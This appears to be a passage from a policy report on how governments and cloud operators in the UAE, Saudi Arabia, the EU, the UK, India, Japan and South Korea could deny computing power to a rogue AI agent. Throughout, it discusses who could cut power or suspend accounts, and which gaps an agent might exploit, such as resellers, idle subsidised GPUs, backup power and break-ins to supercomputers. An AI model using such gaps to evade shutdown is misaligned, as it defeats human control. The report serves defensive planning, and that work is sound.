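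Saudi Arabia has also been attacked, though apparently not at its AI sites. A Houthi attack on Riyadh's airport on October 10 killed at least 13 people. The kingdom then postponed an investment conference where Humain's chief executive was due to speak. Humain still announced its Nvidia order later that month, in Berlin.

Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE government was revising plans for the 5-gigawatt campus. Four of them said it would probably become a network of data centres across the country. The first phase would stay where it is, with some extra protection. Officials were also considering underground buildings, air defences and duplicated power and cooling, and might put the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review.

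Spreading the campus out would not add a government to the minimum coalition, since every site would still be in the UAE, but officials might have to reach several buildings at once. The backup power that keeps a data centre running after a missile strike would also keep it running if someone cut the electricity supply from outside, so stopping the machines would depend even more on the operator's own staff.

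### Who could stop a customer's work

The contracts for these sites aren't public, so what each company could do must be inferred from its role. At Stargate UAE, Khazna's staff could cut the power or cooling to a hall. Khazna told Khaleej Times that it had built an in-house team of more than 230 specialists and that nobody else would run its data centres. But cutting the power would stop every customer's work in the hall, so it is a poor way to deal with one suspicious account. OpenAI and Oracle, which Sovereign Fields' *Global AI Sovereignty Intelligence Map* lists as the cluster's operators, could suspend the account without affecting other customers.

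American operators could probably stop the machines from outside the country, as long as their remote access worked. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cyber security, said in November that the protection of data centres had to cover every vendor with remote access to them (Khaleej Times, *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach*, 2026). Tighter rules on remote access would make it harder for an intruder to take over the machines, but they might also slow down an American operator trying to stop them.

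The Emirati government could order Khazna to shut down a hall, order the companies that run the machines to drop a customer, or have the electricity cut, since state-backed companies plan much of the country's power generation and transmission. Sheikh Tahnoun might speed this up, because he both controls Khazna and advises on national security. If he refused, though, a foreign government would have few other people in Abu Dhabi to ask.

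Oracle could suspend an account on the Abu Dhabi cloud, and the department that owns the system could tell Oracle to do so. The users are mostly public bodies, so a suspension might interrupt government services. Oracle would presumably want the department's agreement first, even if its contract didn't require it.

Humain Cloud is the clearest case of a site where cutting off a customer requires the host government's help. Humain owns and runs the service, so Saudi Arabia is both the host government and the operator's home government. The United States can threaten to withhold future chips, but there is no American operator at the site for it to order. At Amazon's planned zone in Riyadh, either government could order Amazon to stop serving a customer.

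Denying a rogue AI compute at Oxagon may involve three governments without requiring all of them to act. Nebius could suspend its own customers, and DataVolt could cut off Nebius. The Saudi government could order either company to act, and the Dutch government could put pressure on Nebius, which has its headquarters in the Netherlands.

### Conditions on American chips

The US Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that even large American companies used to need licences for their Emirati data centres, which could take months to get. In return for access to American technology, the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States.

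*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), a rule that took effect on July 10, 2026, keeps the licence requirement for advanced chips but exempts a list of approved recipients. The exemption applies only if the final recipient and all end users are on the list. The list includes Emirati government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. State-owned corporations and government contractors don't qualify as agencies. MGX is not on the list, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security says it intends to review licence applications involving MGX favourably.

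Other companies can apply to join, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* notes that purchasers and intermediaries do not need approval if the final recipient and the end users have it. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* explains that the rule widens access for recipients that BIS approves by name and leaves the licensing system in place, correcting some press coverage that described the UAE as licence-free.

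The rule also covers transfers inside the UAE. For example, transferring G42's chips to an unlisted Emirati company would require a US licence. If companies obey, BIS should have a fairly good idea of who holds the chips, and its export control officer in the country can help check. That could save time in tracing a rogue AI agent from a building to an operator.

But the rule covers who receives hardware, not who rents it over the internet, and it sets out no procedure for making an operator drop a customer. If BIS withdrew an approval, it would stop the next shipment, but the chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep running. The threat of withdrawal might still persuade a government that wants hundreds of thousands more chips. I would not expect it to work within hours, and a government with good reasons to refuse might accept the loss.

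The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on April 6, 2027, unless BIS renews them or the two firms become "U.S. companies", a term the rule does not explain. Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) that they had never seen such a clause and didn't know how G42 could satisfy it. Incorporating in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority stake or put its sensitive operations under a separate American-controlled board. G42 has held exploratory talks about selling a majority to American companies, but no deal had emerged by early November.

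The UAE is now both the host country for the machines that Core42 runs on Emirati soil and the company's home country. If Core42 moved its headquarters and management to the United States, the US government would gain authority over the company, and either government could order a shutdown. A registered address in Delaware would give the US government much less authority, because the people with the administrator passwords would still be in Abu Dhabi.

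None of this applies directly to Humain, because the July rule covers only the UAE. The Commerce Department does not publish individual licences, so the conditions on Humain's 35,000 chips are not public. They may include reporting or security duties that would help with compute denial, but outsiders can't rely on them.

### Data embassies

A data embassy is a set of data or machines that one state, the guest, keeps on another state's territory under the guest's own law. Estonia pioneered the idea with a 2017 agreement to keep copies of important government records in Luxembourg. The agreement protects the premises much as diplomatic law protects an embassy, so Luxembourg's officials need Estonia's permission to enter.

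Gulf governments want to offer foreign customers something similar. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that puts foreign customers' data in its data centres under the law of their home country. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator proposed a Global AI Hub Law with three options. A foreign government could have a data centre for its own use, an operator could run one under an agreement with that government, or a service provider could host customers' data under the law of a chosen foreign state.

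G42 has its own version, called Digital Embassies. Sovereign Fields says these let foreign states run AI work in clusters that meet their sovereignty requirements, but it names no state that has signed up. It is also a weak source on the UAE, because its $3.54 billion figure for Stargate UAE is the same as the budget CNAS gives for the Abu Dhabi cloud, and far below the $30 billion Reuters gives for Stargate.

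These arrangements can require two governments to consent where one would otherwise be enough. Under a strong data-embassy agreement, the host government promises not to enter the site or order a shutdown without the guest's permission. The guest has legal authority over the machines but no police in the host country, so it may need the host's help to enforce an order. If each government independently has a 90% chance of agreeing within a day, as in the earlier illustration, the chance that both agree is 81%.

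That is the worst case, and much depends on the agreement's wording. An agreement that protects only stored data might leave the host free to stop a running program. The operator might also keep a contractual right to suspend any user, which would let it act without waiting for either government. A data embassy that serves only a foreign ministry's own staff has little or no capacity to rent out.

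The Saudi options that involve commercial operators could matter more, because they might admit ordinary customers. The machines on a large campus could then fall under the laws of many guest states, even though the machines were all in one country and one company ran the building. Before asking for permission to stop a rogue AI agent there, a coalition would have to find out which state's law covered the servers the agent was using.

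## Public supercomputers and state-backed campuses: France and its neighbours

European governments support AI computing by buying supercomputers, which they let researchers and companies use, and by helping private investors build campuses that will sell computing capacity. A rogue AI agent would struggle to get time on a public supercomputer without staff looking at its application. The commercial campuses will be far larger, and their owners need paying customers.

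### Supercomputers that public bodies own

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is an EU body in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers together with national governments. Its board consists of the European Commission, 38 participating states and three private members, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories*. It also runs a network of AI Factories, which are supercomputing centres with machines suited to AI and staff who help companies use them. EuroHPC JU counts 19 AI Factories and 13 smaller "antennas". The factories are in 16 member states, according to the European Commission's *EU announces AI Factories Antennas across Member States and partner countries*.

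The antennas don't matter much for a count of host governments. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC AI Factories* (2026) explains that antennas provide remote access to a supercomputer at an AI Factory, so a country can join the network without buying its own. Some of the 19 factories are also still waiting for their new machines, and Austria's was only at the tender stage in spring 2026.

The EU and national governments have together committed more than €2.6 billion to the factories and antennas, according to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*. The largest machine is JUPITER, at Jülich in western Germany. EuroHPC JU paid for half of it, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia each paid a quarter. EuroHPC JU owns JUPITER, but a public research centre in Jülich runs it. In Vienna, EuroHPC JU will own the machine, the university TU Wien will house it and a separate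 organisation will operate it, according to EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, delivery, installation and maintenance of hardware and software* (2026).

France also has national machines that don't belong to EuroHPC JU. GENCI, a public company that buys computers for French research, owns Jean Zay near Paris and Adastra in Montpellier. The 112 accelerators in Montpellier that CNAS lists are part of Adastra.

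| Machine | Owner | Operator | Accelerators | Status and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Jülich | EuroHPC JU | Jülich Supercomputing Centre | About 24,000 H100-equivalents | Operating, November 2026 |
| Alice Recoque, near Paris | EuroHPC JU | CEA, a French public research body | Not counted here | Due in 2027 |
| Jean Zay, near Paris | GENCI | IDRIS, part of the research body CNRS | 1,456 H100s and some older chips | Operating, 2025 |
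| Adastra, 2024 extension | GENCI | CINES, a public computing centre | 112 AMD chips | Operating, June 2026 |

JUPITER ranked fifth in the world on the TOP500 list in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). But the TOP500 measures the high-precision arithmetic that scientific simulations need, and many companies don't enter their AI clusters. JUPITER is fairly small by the standards of commercial AI. Its 24,000 H100-equivalents are about 0.14% of the estimated world total of 17.1 million, and xAI's Colossus already had 200,000 chips in March 2025.

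### Who gets time on a public machine

Scientists who want time on JUPITER have to submit a proposal, and reviewers judge whether the work is worthwhile and suits the machine. Nobody can rent it with a credit card. EuroHPC JU gives out a share of the time that reflects what the EU paid, and the host country gives out the rest. GENCI reviews proposals for French machines in a similar way. AI Factories have shorter procedures for start-ups and other small companies, which get the time for free. Applicants still have to belong to an eligible organisation and say what the computing is for.

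The centres then check the people who will log in. IDRIS, for example, accepts connections to Jean Zay only from network addresses that users have registered. None of these checks was designed for rogue AI agents, and a request for a few hours of trial access presumably gets less scrutiny than one for a year-long project. But the checks do tell the operator who each user is supposed to be, which is often the slowest thing to find out at a commercial cloud with resellers.

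Supercomputer scheduling is another obstacle. A user submits a job, and software starts it when enough chips are free and ends it after a fixed time, often about a day. To keep running, an agent would have to rejoin the queue repeatedly, using up an allowance that someone is tracking. This protection may weaken as AI Factories add services that run models continuously for companies.

An intruder, however, doesn't need to apply for time. In May 2020, operators in Britain, Germany and Switzerland took academic supercomputers offline after attackers got in with stolen login details. If a rogue AI agent were to take over all of JUPITER, it could run about 3,000 copies of a model that needs eight H100s per copy. So a coalition can't ignore public machines, but it should usually find it easy to get them taken offline. Their operators are public bodies that have disconnected machines before and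 lose no rental income by doing so.

### France's commercial campuses

The French government has also backed campuses that private companies would run for profit. In May 2025 its investment bank, Bpifrance, announced a 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris with Abu Dhabi's MGX, Nvidia and Mistral, the best-known French AI developer. The partners planned to start construction in the second half of 2026 and begin operating in 2028.

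If each chip needs 2.3 to 3.3 kilowatts, as in Humain's October order, 1.4 gigawatts would be enough for about 420,000 to 610,000 accelerators, at least 17 times as many as JUPITER has. Mistral is an obvious customer, but a campus this size would probably need others. As at Stargate UAE, the amount of rentable capacity will depend on who they are.

In June 2025 Mistral announced a smaller project of its own, a cloud service called Mistral Compute that would start with 18,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in a data centre south of Paris. Each chip is more than twice as powerful as an H100, so the first phase alone would have more AI computing power than JUPITER. Mistral wants to rent out this capacity as anything from bare servers to ready-made AI services. France would be both the host government and the operator's home government, so if it refused to act, no other government could give Mistral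 a direct order.

Fluidstack, a neocloud founded in Britain, signed a memorandum of understanding with the French government in February 2025 for a 1-gigawatt campus. The company planned to have the first part running in 2026. A memorandum is a weak commitment, so the campus counts only as announced capacity.

The French government has less control over these state-backed sites than over Jean Zay. Bpifrance can put people on a board and influence who gets a contract, but it cannot log in and suspend a customer. In an emergency the government would have to persuade or order the operator to act, as it would at a campus with no public money, though it might already know whom to contact.

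Europe 2031 reports that most European AI compute is in the Nordic countries today. It forecasts that Europe's largest clusters in 2031 will include gigawatt-scale projects in France and Portugal. These projects would give the French and Portuguese governments a large say over European capacity, which neither has yet.

### The EU's planned gigafactories

Under the EU's AI gigafactories programme, private consortia would build and run very large data centres at their own expense, and public bodies would commit in advance to buying part of the computing time. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide the programme into medium and large projects and estimate that each gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion.

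| | Medium (Lot 1) | Large (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Maximum EU payment per project | €500 million | €1 billion |
| Deadline for bids | February 4, 2027 | December 30, 2026 |

National governments must at least match the EU payments, and the EU's share can't exceed 17% of what the consortium spends on computing equipment. If all seven projects went ahead at the minimum size, they would open with 220,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1.3% of the world total. After expansion they would have 600,000, or 3.5%. Both shares will be much smaller, because the world total will have grown a lot by the time any of these sites opens. The campus near Paris could have more computing power than all seven combined, though the consortia may build above the minimum.

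No gigafactory was under construction in early December 2026. EuroHPC JU opened the call for bids in July with a deadline of November 12. It had received no bids by late October, when it moved the deadline to December 3, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). It then gave medium projects until February so that governments could finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). On November 25 it moved the deadline for large projects to December 30. The Commission still expects to choose winners in early 2027. The winning consortia would have up to 18 months after signing to open, so one that signed in mid-2027 could open as late as the end of 2028.

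Several groups are preparing bids. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* lists the French telecoms companies Orange and Iliad as members of the AION consortium, and says that Deutsche Telekom is considering a bid but remains wary of the economics. According to Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, three participants in the process told the Reporter portal that they doubted the business model, and industry experts told it that very few companies want to rent machines to train their own models. Only €1 billion of the EU's promised €5 billion is available now, and the rest depends on a 2028–2034 budget that governments haven't agreed on. The first 220,000 are far from certain, and the expansion to 600,000 therefore looks considerably less certain than that.

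The tender is unusually strict about customers. Consortia must screen access requests and supervise end users across all of a site's capacity, including any that a hyperscaler or neocloud resells. If a consortium enforces this, investigators would not have to trace a chain of resellers to find out who is using a server. But a consortium with idle chips and loans to repay has a motive to accept customers quickly, so the screening will need outside checks.

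Each gigafactory will have a Public Governance Body to do some of this checking. Agreements with non-EU users will need its approval if they raise security concerns. The body will also monitor what types of users have access, and it can suggest further measures. These powers are mainly useful before an agent gets in. After that, the people who can stop it are the staff of the hosting entity or of the project's coordinator, who must run the core systems from EU territory.

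The specifications are also meant to shield the core systems from the laws of non-EU countries. This is intended to protect European data from foreign demands, but it would also make it harder for the US government to have a customer cut off. Large outside customers such as hyperscalers are exempt and may run their own part of the site under their own arrangements. The US government might therefore have authority over an American company's hall in a gigafactory but not over the neighbouring hall.

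### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom, which is outside the EU, has its own version of both arrangements. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the investor Matt Clifford wrote for the British government in January 2025, describes three tiers of compute. Sovereign compute is capacity that the public sector owns or allocates. Domestic compute is in Britain, but private companies own and run it. International compute is capacity that Britain gets through agreements with other countries.

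The AI Research Resource is the main part of the sovereign tier. Its largest machine in 2025 was Isambard-AI, which the University of Bristol runs. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about equal to an H100. Researchers apply for time much as they do for JUPITER. Companies are already planning much bigger private sites. In September 2025 Microsoft and the British neocloud Nscale announced a data centre at Loughton, near London, due in 2027 with about 23,000 newer Nvidia chips.

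To deny compute to a rogue AI, the British government could have work stopped in the sovereign and domestic tiers, since all of those machines are on British soil. A British researcher might have a contractual right to use a machine in the international tier, but that wouldn't give British police any authority in the country that hosts it.

### Whether the EU acts as one government

Compute denial would be much simpler if a single decision in Brussels could stop machines in all 27 member states. The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026), an overview of the arguments for building more data centres in Europe, lists whether Europe can act as one as an open question, mainly in relation to trade negotiations with American companies. The power to order a data centre to stop a customer's work is a much narrower matter, and EU law fairly clearly leaves most of that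 power with the member states.

On November 26, 2026, the Portuguese cabinet declared the country's bid for an AI gigafactory to be of strategic national interest. This guarantees a grid connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes if the bid wins, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026). The government has also authorised up to €200 million for computing time at the site between 2027 and 2033 and expects EuroHPC JU to match this in the first phase. ABC Color's *Portugal declara de interés estratégico la candidatura a una gigafábrica de IA* (2026) puts the total investment at about €4 billion, with private companies taking part.

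If the site opens and a rogue AI agent rents servers there, EuroHPC JU, as a customer with a contract, could complain, demand an audit or perhaps withhold payment. None of these would stop a program within hours. The European Commission has stronger powers under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. That could help if the developer still controls the model, but it would do little about a stolen copy in Portugal, because these powers apply to the company that supplies the model, not to the company that rents out the servers.

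The EU can also impose sanctions that forbid anyone in the 27 countries to provide money or resources to a listed person or organisation. These apply in every member country at once, as compute denial requires. But the Council of the EU, where the national governments meet, has to agree on them unanimously. An AI agent is not a legal person, so the Council would also need to identify a person or company behind it to list. If each government had a 90% chance of agreeing within a day, as in the earlier illustration, the chance that all 27 would agree is only about 6%. The real odds should be better, partly because a government can abstain without blocking the decision. Even so, a coalition that needed only Portugal's cooperation should not wait for the other 26 governments.

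Portugal has the police, the courts and the authority over the electricity supply, and the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. The European Commission has no police force to send to the building. Portugal could send officers there on its own authority, though what Portuguese law would let them demand of the operator is a separate question.

A second member state can have authority over the same site. Under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law, a cloud or data-centre company answers to the authorities of the country where it has its main EU establishment, even for machines elsewhere in the EU. Portugal has been negotiating a joint bid with Spain, whose consortium includes the Spanish government, Banco Santander and Telefónica, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. If a company based in Madrid ran the Portuguese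 machines, Spain would supervise their cybersecurity and could put pressure on the managers. Either government might then be able to get the work stopped, which would help a coalition as long as the two didn't give conflicting orders.

Member states act much more like one government when they need records. Since August 2026, EU rules on electronic evidence have let a judicial authority in one member state directly order a cloud company in another to hand over data. The company normally has ten days, or eight hours in an emergency such as an imminent threat to critical infrastructure. Denmark doesn't take part, and the order has to be part of a criminal case. For most of the EU, the rules could still remove some of the delay in tracing an agent from an internet address to a customer account.

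JUPITER is a special case because an EU body, EuroHPC JU, owns it. EU law protects the Union's property from seizure and similar measures by national authorities unless the Court of Justice agrees, and this protection probably extends to EuroHPC JU's machines. A German decision to impound the whole machine might therefore need the Court's agreement, but an order for staff in Jülich to close one user's account presumably would not. In practice, the operator would almost certainly disconnect an intruder long before the legal question was settled.

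Planned sites in several countries complicate the count. Nokia, Telia, Nscale and two other companies want to build a single gigafactory with sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, partly to reduce reliance on any one location, according to Nokia's *European technology leaders form AI Gigafactory Northern consortium* (2026). If an agent's work could move between the sites, stopping it by police action might require all four governments, because the work could move to Finland if Estonia closed its site.

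However, EuroHPC JU's tender requires a gigafactory of this kind to have one governance structure and to function as one technical system. An administrator with access to the whole system could close an account at every site at once. If the operator gives one team that access, rather than splitting it between four national companies, the government of the country where the operator is based could order the closure by itself. The consortium hasn't published enough detail to show how access will be divided.

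A coalition should therefore count the EU as up to 27 governments when it needs to force operators to act. Forcing every AI Factory to shut down could require 16 of those governments, but the factories' machines together hold a very small share of the world's accelerators, and their public operators would probably cooperate anyway. The count matters more for commercial sites, where it depends on how many member states end up with large campuses.

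## Subsidised private clouds: India, Japan, South Korea and smaller programmes

In India, Japan and South Korea, much of the public money for AI computing goes to private companies that run the machines. India pays part of the user's bill, Japan pays part of the cost of building the machines, and South Korea has bought chips and placed them with cloud companies. One such programme can create a dozen or more operators. They are all in the same government's territory, so the minimum coalition of governments need not grow, but keeping a rogue AI agent out still requires reaching each operator.

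### How the IndiaAI Mission approves companies

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about 104 billion rupees, or $1.2 billion). According to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*, 44% of the budget is for computing capacity. The state gives users a discount on using machines that private companies have installed, rather than buying chips itself, as Abhishek Singh, who headed the mission, explained in The Indian Express' *India’s GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end*.

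The mission calls its approval process empanelment. In August 2024 the electronics and IT ministry (MeitY) invited cloud companies to bid. Small firms complained that the terms shut them out, and the ministry halved the turnover required of a lead bidder from 1 billion rupees to 500 million, according to *Government relaxes eligibility norms for procuring 10000 GPUs to benefit small players*. Nineteen companies applied. Officials cut the list to 13 after checking the basic requirements and to ten after a technical review, according to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025).

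Those ten companies then quoted prices for each type of chip they could supply. The lowest bidder for a chip won a place, and the other bidders for that chip could join by matching its price. This gave the ministry a single low price for each chip from several suppliers, whereas an ordinary tender might have produced one winner per chip. The approvals last 36 months and may be extended by 12.

Later rounds raised the number of approved companies to 15 by August 2026, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The companies range from Jio and Tata Communications, part of two of India's largest business groups, to small IT firms. Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* lists data centres in six cities.

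Some of the 15 may not operate the chips they offer. Locuz, for example, offered Amazon's Inferentia and Trainium chips, which Amazon keeps in its own data centres. Amazon would presumably run those machines while Locuz resold time on them, so Locuz might have to pass an order on to an American company.

### GPUs promised and GPUs installed

The mission's original goal was 10,000 GPUs. Companies offered 18,693 in the first round, and the official total passed 38,000 by December 2025 and 45,000 by June 2026. These totals count GPUs that companies have "onboarded", which doesn't mean the chips are running. By June 2025 the mission had approved 34,333, but companies had installed only about 17,300, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*. There seems to be no later public count of installed chips. In February 2026 Singh expected about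 100,000 by the end of the year, more than double the June total.

If all 45,000 were running and each counted as one H100, they would be about 0.26% of the estimated world total. The true share is probably lower, because the bids also included much weaker chips.

### What the user pays and what the state pays

In January 2025 the lowest on-demand bids for a single H100 ranged from 140 to 252 rupees an hour, depending on the version, compared with published market prices of 378 to 480 rupees. The mission also pays up to 40% of an approved user's bill. Rajya Sabha (2025), an answer to India's upper house of parliament, gives an average lowest bid of 115 rupees across all chips, which would be 69 rupees after the full 40% subsidy. Officials usually quote 65 rupees, which is also an average. The Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission* put the subsidised price of an H100 at 92 rupees in July 2025.

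A start-up that reserves a server with eight H100s for 30 days buys 5,760 GPU-hours. At 149 rupees per GPU-hour, the lowest bid for this kind of reservation, the bill is 858,240 rupees. With the full subsidy, the state pays 343,296 rupees and the start-up pays 514,944 (about $5,900), a fifth of the published market price.

The largest early allocation was more than 500 times that size. Sarvam, an Indian AI developer, got 4,096 H100s from the data-centre company Yotta. The state's share of the project's 2.47 billion rupee cost was 987 million, again 40%. According to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*, the government has since offered to pay the whole computing bill for start-ups that build foundation models (large general-purpose models). Other users still get at most 40%.

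It is hard to tell how much computing the subsidies have paid for, because the published figures conflict. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* showed a total of 13.3 billion rupees in May 2026, while ANI reports that the mission had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours by August. Even if the state had paid the whole bill at 150 rupees an hour, 13.3 billion rupees would buy about 88 million GPU-hours. The 9.3 million may leave out the foundation-model projects.

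### Who may apply, and who can rent without applying

Applicants log in to the mission's portal with a government digital identity, upload documents and wait for an official to verify them. IndiaAI's *Are You Eligible?* lists criteria for each type of user. A researcher can qualify with 150 citations, for instance, while start-ups need official recognition or evidence of AI experience and income. Government bodies are the largest group of users, with 78 of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission*.

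The Centre for Society and Policy (2026), at the Indian Institute of Science, describes how approval works. If a senior researcher asks for no subsidy and needs at most 50 GPUs and 5,000 GPU-hours, the system approves the request automatically when chips are available. A student making the same request needs an endorsement from an authorised institution. A committee reviews larger requests and all requests for a subsidy.

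IndiaAI says that after approval it restricts the network addresses users can connect from and regularly audits the services. Leases may also be short. A consultant quoted in *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) complained that a seven-day limit disrupts long jobs. This limit helps with compute denial in the same way as the time limits on European supercomputers.

The portal also has a public table with columns for each applicant's name, the number and type of GPUs, and the company that supplies them. If investigators traced a rogue AI agent to one of the 15 companies, they could look up its subsidised customers before the company handed over any records.

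But commercial customers don't have to use the portal, and they may soon matter more. In October 2026 officials said the government was likely to encourage the approved companies to sell computing to anyone in the world at commercial rates, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The companies had asked for this because Indian demand was too low. An October analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, cited by Financial Express, found that nearly 80% of the mission's GPUs were unused.

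If that is right, about 36,000 of the 45,000 chips were idle, and a rogue AI agent would have few customers to compete with. As its other remedy, the government plans to buy five years of computing time in advance, in a new round for 10,000 GPUs, and give it to approved applicants. This is safer because the portal's checks would still apply to that time.

India is also adding a few public operators. The government has ordered a machine of about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 billion billion calculations per second) for its own data centre in Delhi. That would equal roughly 1,100 H100s if the figure refers to the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. Gujarat has started a separate service for its departments and selected start-ups, and a state company, Gujarat Informatics Limited, manages it, according to Prokerala's *Gujarat rolls out state-wide GPU framework to support AI projects* (2026).

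### Japan

Japan's economy ministry, METI, subsidises companies that install machines and find their own customers. Its cloud programme, which CNAS includes in its index, operates under a 2022 economic security law, under which cloud computing counts as a critical supply. In June 2023, METI awarded one of the first grants to Sakura Internet, a hosting company in Osaka. The grant was worth up to 6.8 billion yen, about half the cost of a system with some 2,000 GPUs.

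Much larger grants followed in 2024. In April METI offered five companies up to 72.5 billion yen in total, including 50.1 billion for Sakura. The other four were the telecoms company KDDI and the smaller firms GMO Internet, Highreso and Rutilea. In May it offered SoftBank up to 42.1 billion yen. The two rounds came to about 115 billion yen, or roughly $730 million at the time, with 80% of it for Sakura and SoftBank.

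Sakura planned to have about 10,000 GPUs by the end of 2027. SoftBank said in July 2025 that it already had more than 10,000, though it paid for many of these itself. So Japan's programme has fewer operators than India's, and the two largest may have a substantial share of the chips.

METI probably knows less about who uses the machines it subsidises than the Indian government does, because Indian users must apply to the state for a subsidy, while Japanese users become customers of Sakura or SoftBank. Foreign companies, including Chinese ones, also rent chips in Japan. METI could require the companies it subsidises to report on their customers. Without that requirement, a tracing request would have to start with the company.

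Japan also has a public AI machine, ABCI 3.0, which the national research institute AIST runs for researchers and companies. It opened in January 2025 with 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so ABCI 3.0 has roughly a quarter of JUPITER's computing power.

### South Korea

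The South Korean government buys chips but leaves private companies to run many of them. In 2025 it set aside 1.46 trillion won, a little over $1 billion, and chose three cloud companies to install 13,136 Nvidia GPUs. NHN Cloud was to have 7,656, Naver Cloud 3,056 and Kakao 2,424. Most of the GPUs are B200s, each more than twice as powerful as an H100, so the purchase comes to about 26,000 H100-equivalents. That is slightly more than JUPITER, which a single public centre runs.

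South Korea's planned national AI computing centre would put more chips in one place. Two tenders in 2025 drew no bids, partly because the state wanted to own 51% of the operating company. The government then reduced its stake to less than 30%, and a group led by Samsung SDS, an IT company, submitted the only bid that October. It proposed a site in Haenam, in the south-west, with 15,000 accelerators by 2028. With only a minority stake, the state will depend more on Samsung SDS's staff if it ever needs to stop a customer's work.

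Private companies are likely to hold most of South Korea's chips. In October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply the country with more than 260,000 GPUs, up to 50,000 of them for government programmes and the rest for Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai and Naver. Much of the private capacity may never be rented out, because the manufacturers want it for their own factories and products.

A government-funded model may still run on a company's own hardware. According to CNAS, SK Telecom trained A.X K1 for the science ministry's sovereign model project on 1,024 to 1,536 H200s that it had bought itself. A government that funds such a model doesn't necessarily get administrator access to the machines.

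### Smaller programmes

Many national programmes are much smaller than these three. The table lists a few, giving their size in accelerators if that number is public and in money otherwise.

| Host | Programme | Operator | Size | Status and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Helios supercomputer | Cyfronet, a public centre in Kraków | 464 Nvidia accelerators | Operating, June 2026 |
| South Africa | African Compute Initiative | University of Cape Town | $4.2 million grant; about 100 users in the first year | Under construction, June 2026 |
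| Singapore | Expansion of the National Supercomputing Centre | National Supercomputing Centre | S$270 million, including training | Announced, 2024 |
| Singapore | Enterprise Compute Initiative | Existing cloud companies | S$150 million | Announced, 2025 |
| Canada | Sovereign AI Compute Strategy | Private companies and public centres | Up to C$2 billion | Announced, December 2024 |

Helios could run 58 copies of a model that needs eight H100s per copy, and it has less than 0.003% of the world's capacity. It still affects how many governments are needed, because the large clouds offered no accelerators in Poland in October 2023. If a rogue AI agent broke into Helios, a coalition would need Cyfronet's help, and the Polish government's if Cyfronet refused.

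By then, the large clouds already had accelerators in the other three countries in the table, as well as in Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil. A new national programme in any of these countries may add an operator but not a host government. Singapore's S$150 million scheme may not add an operator either, since it pays for companies to use existing clouds.

South Korea's purchase cost about $80,000 per GPU. At that price, a typical small programme with $300 million could buy roughly 3,750 GPUs, or about 8,500 H100-equivalents if they were B200s. Twenty such programmes would have about 1% of today's world total. If they were all in countries without accelerators, they would also add twenty host governments to the 33 that the 2025 cloud census found.

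### Reaching many operators quickly

In the Gulf, a few companies run very large sites. OpenAI and Oracle would run the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, which might hold 60,000 to 86,000 accelerators. India's programme spreads 45,000 accelerators over 15 companies, an average of 3,000 each. A coalition could therefore cover more capacity by calling OpenAI and Oracle than by calling all 15 companies in India's programme.

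Companies vary widely around this average, though. Sunil Gupta, Yotta's chief executive, said in February 2026 that his company owned 60–70% of India's GPU capacity. He has an interest in giving a high figure, but Yotta's plans suggest that it will remain very large. According to Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026), it was preparing in August to order 95,000 more Nvidia chips, which is more than twice the number in the whole mission. The Indian government should therefore contact Yotta first if it needs to deny compute to a rogue AI.

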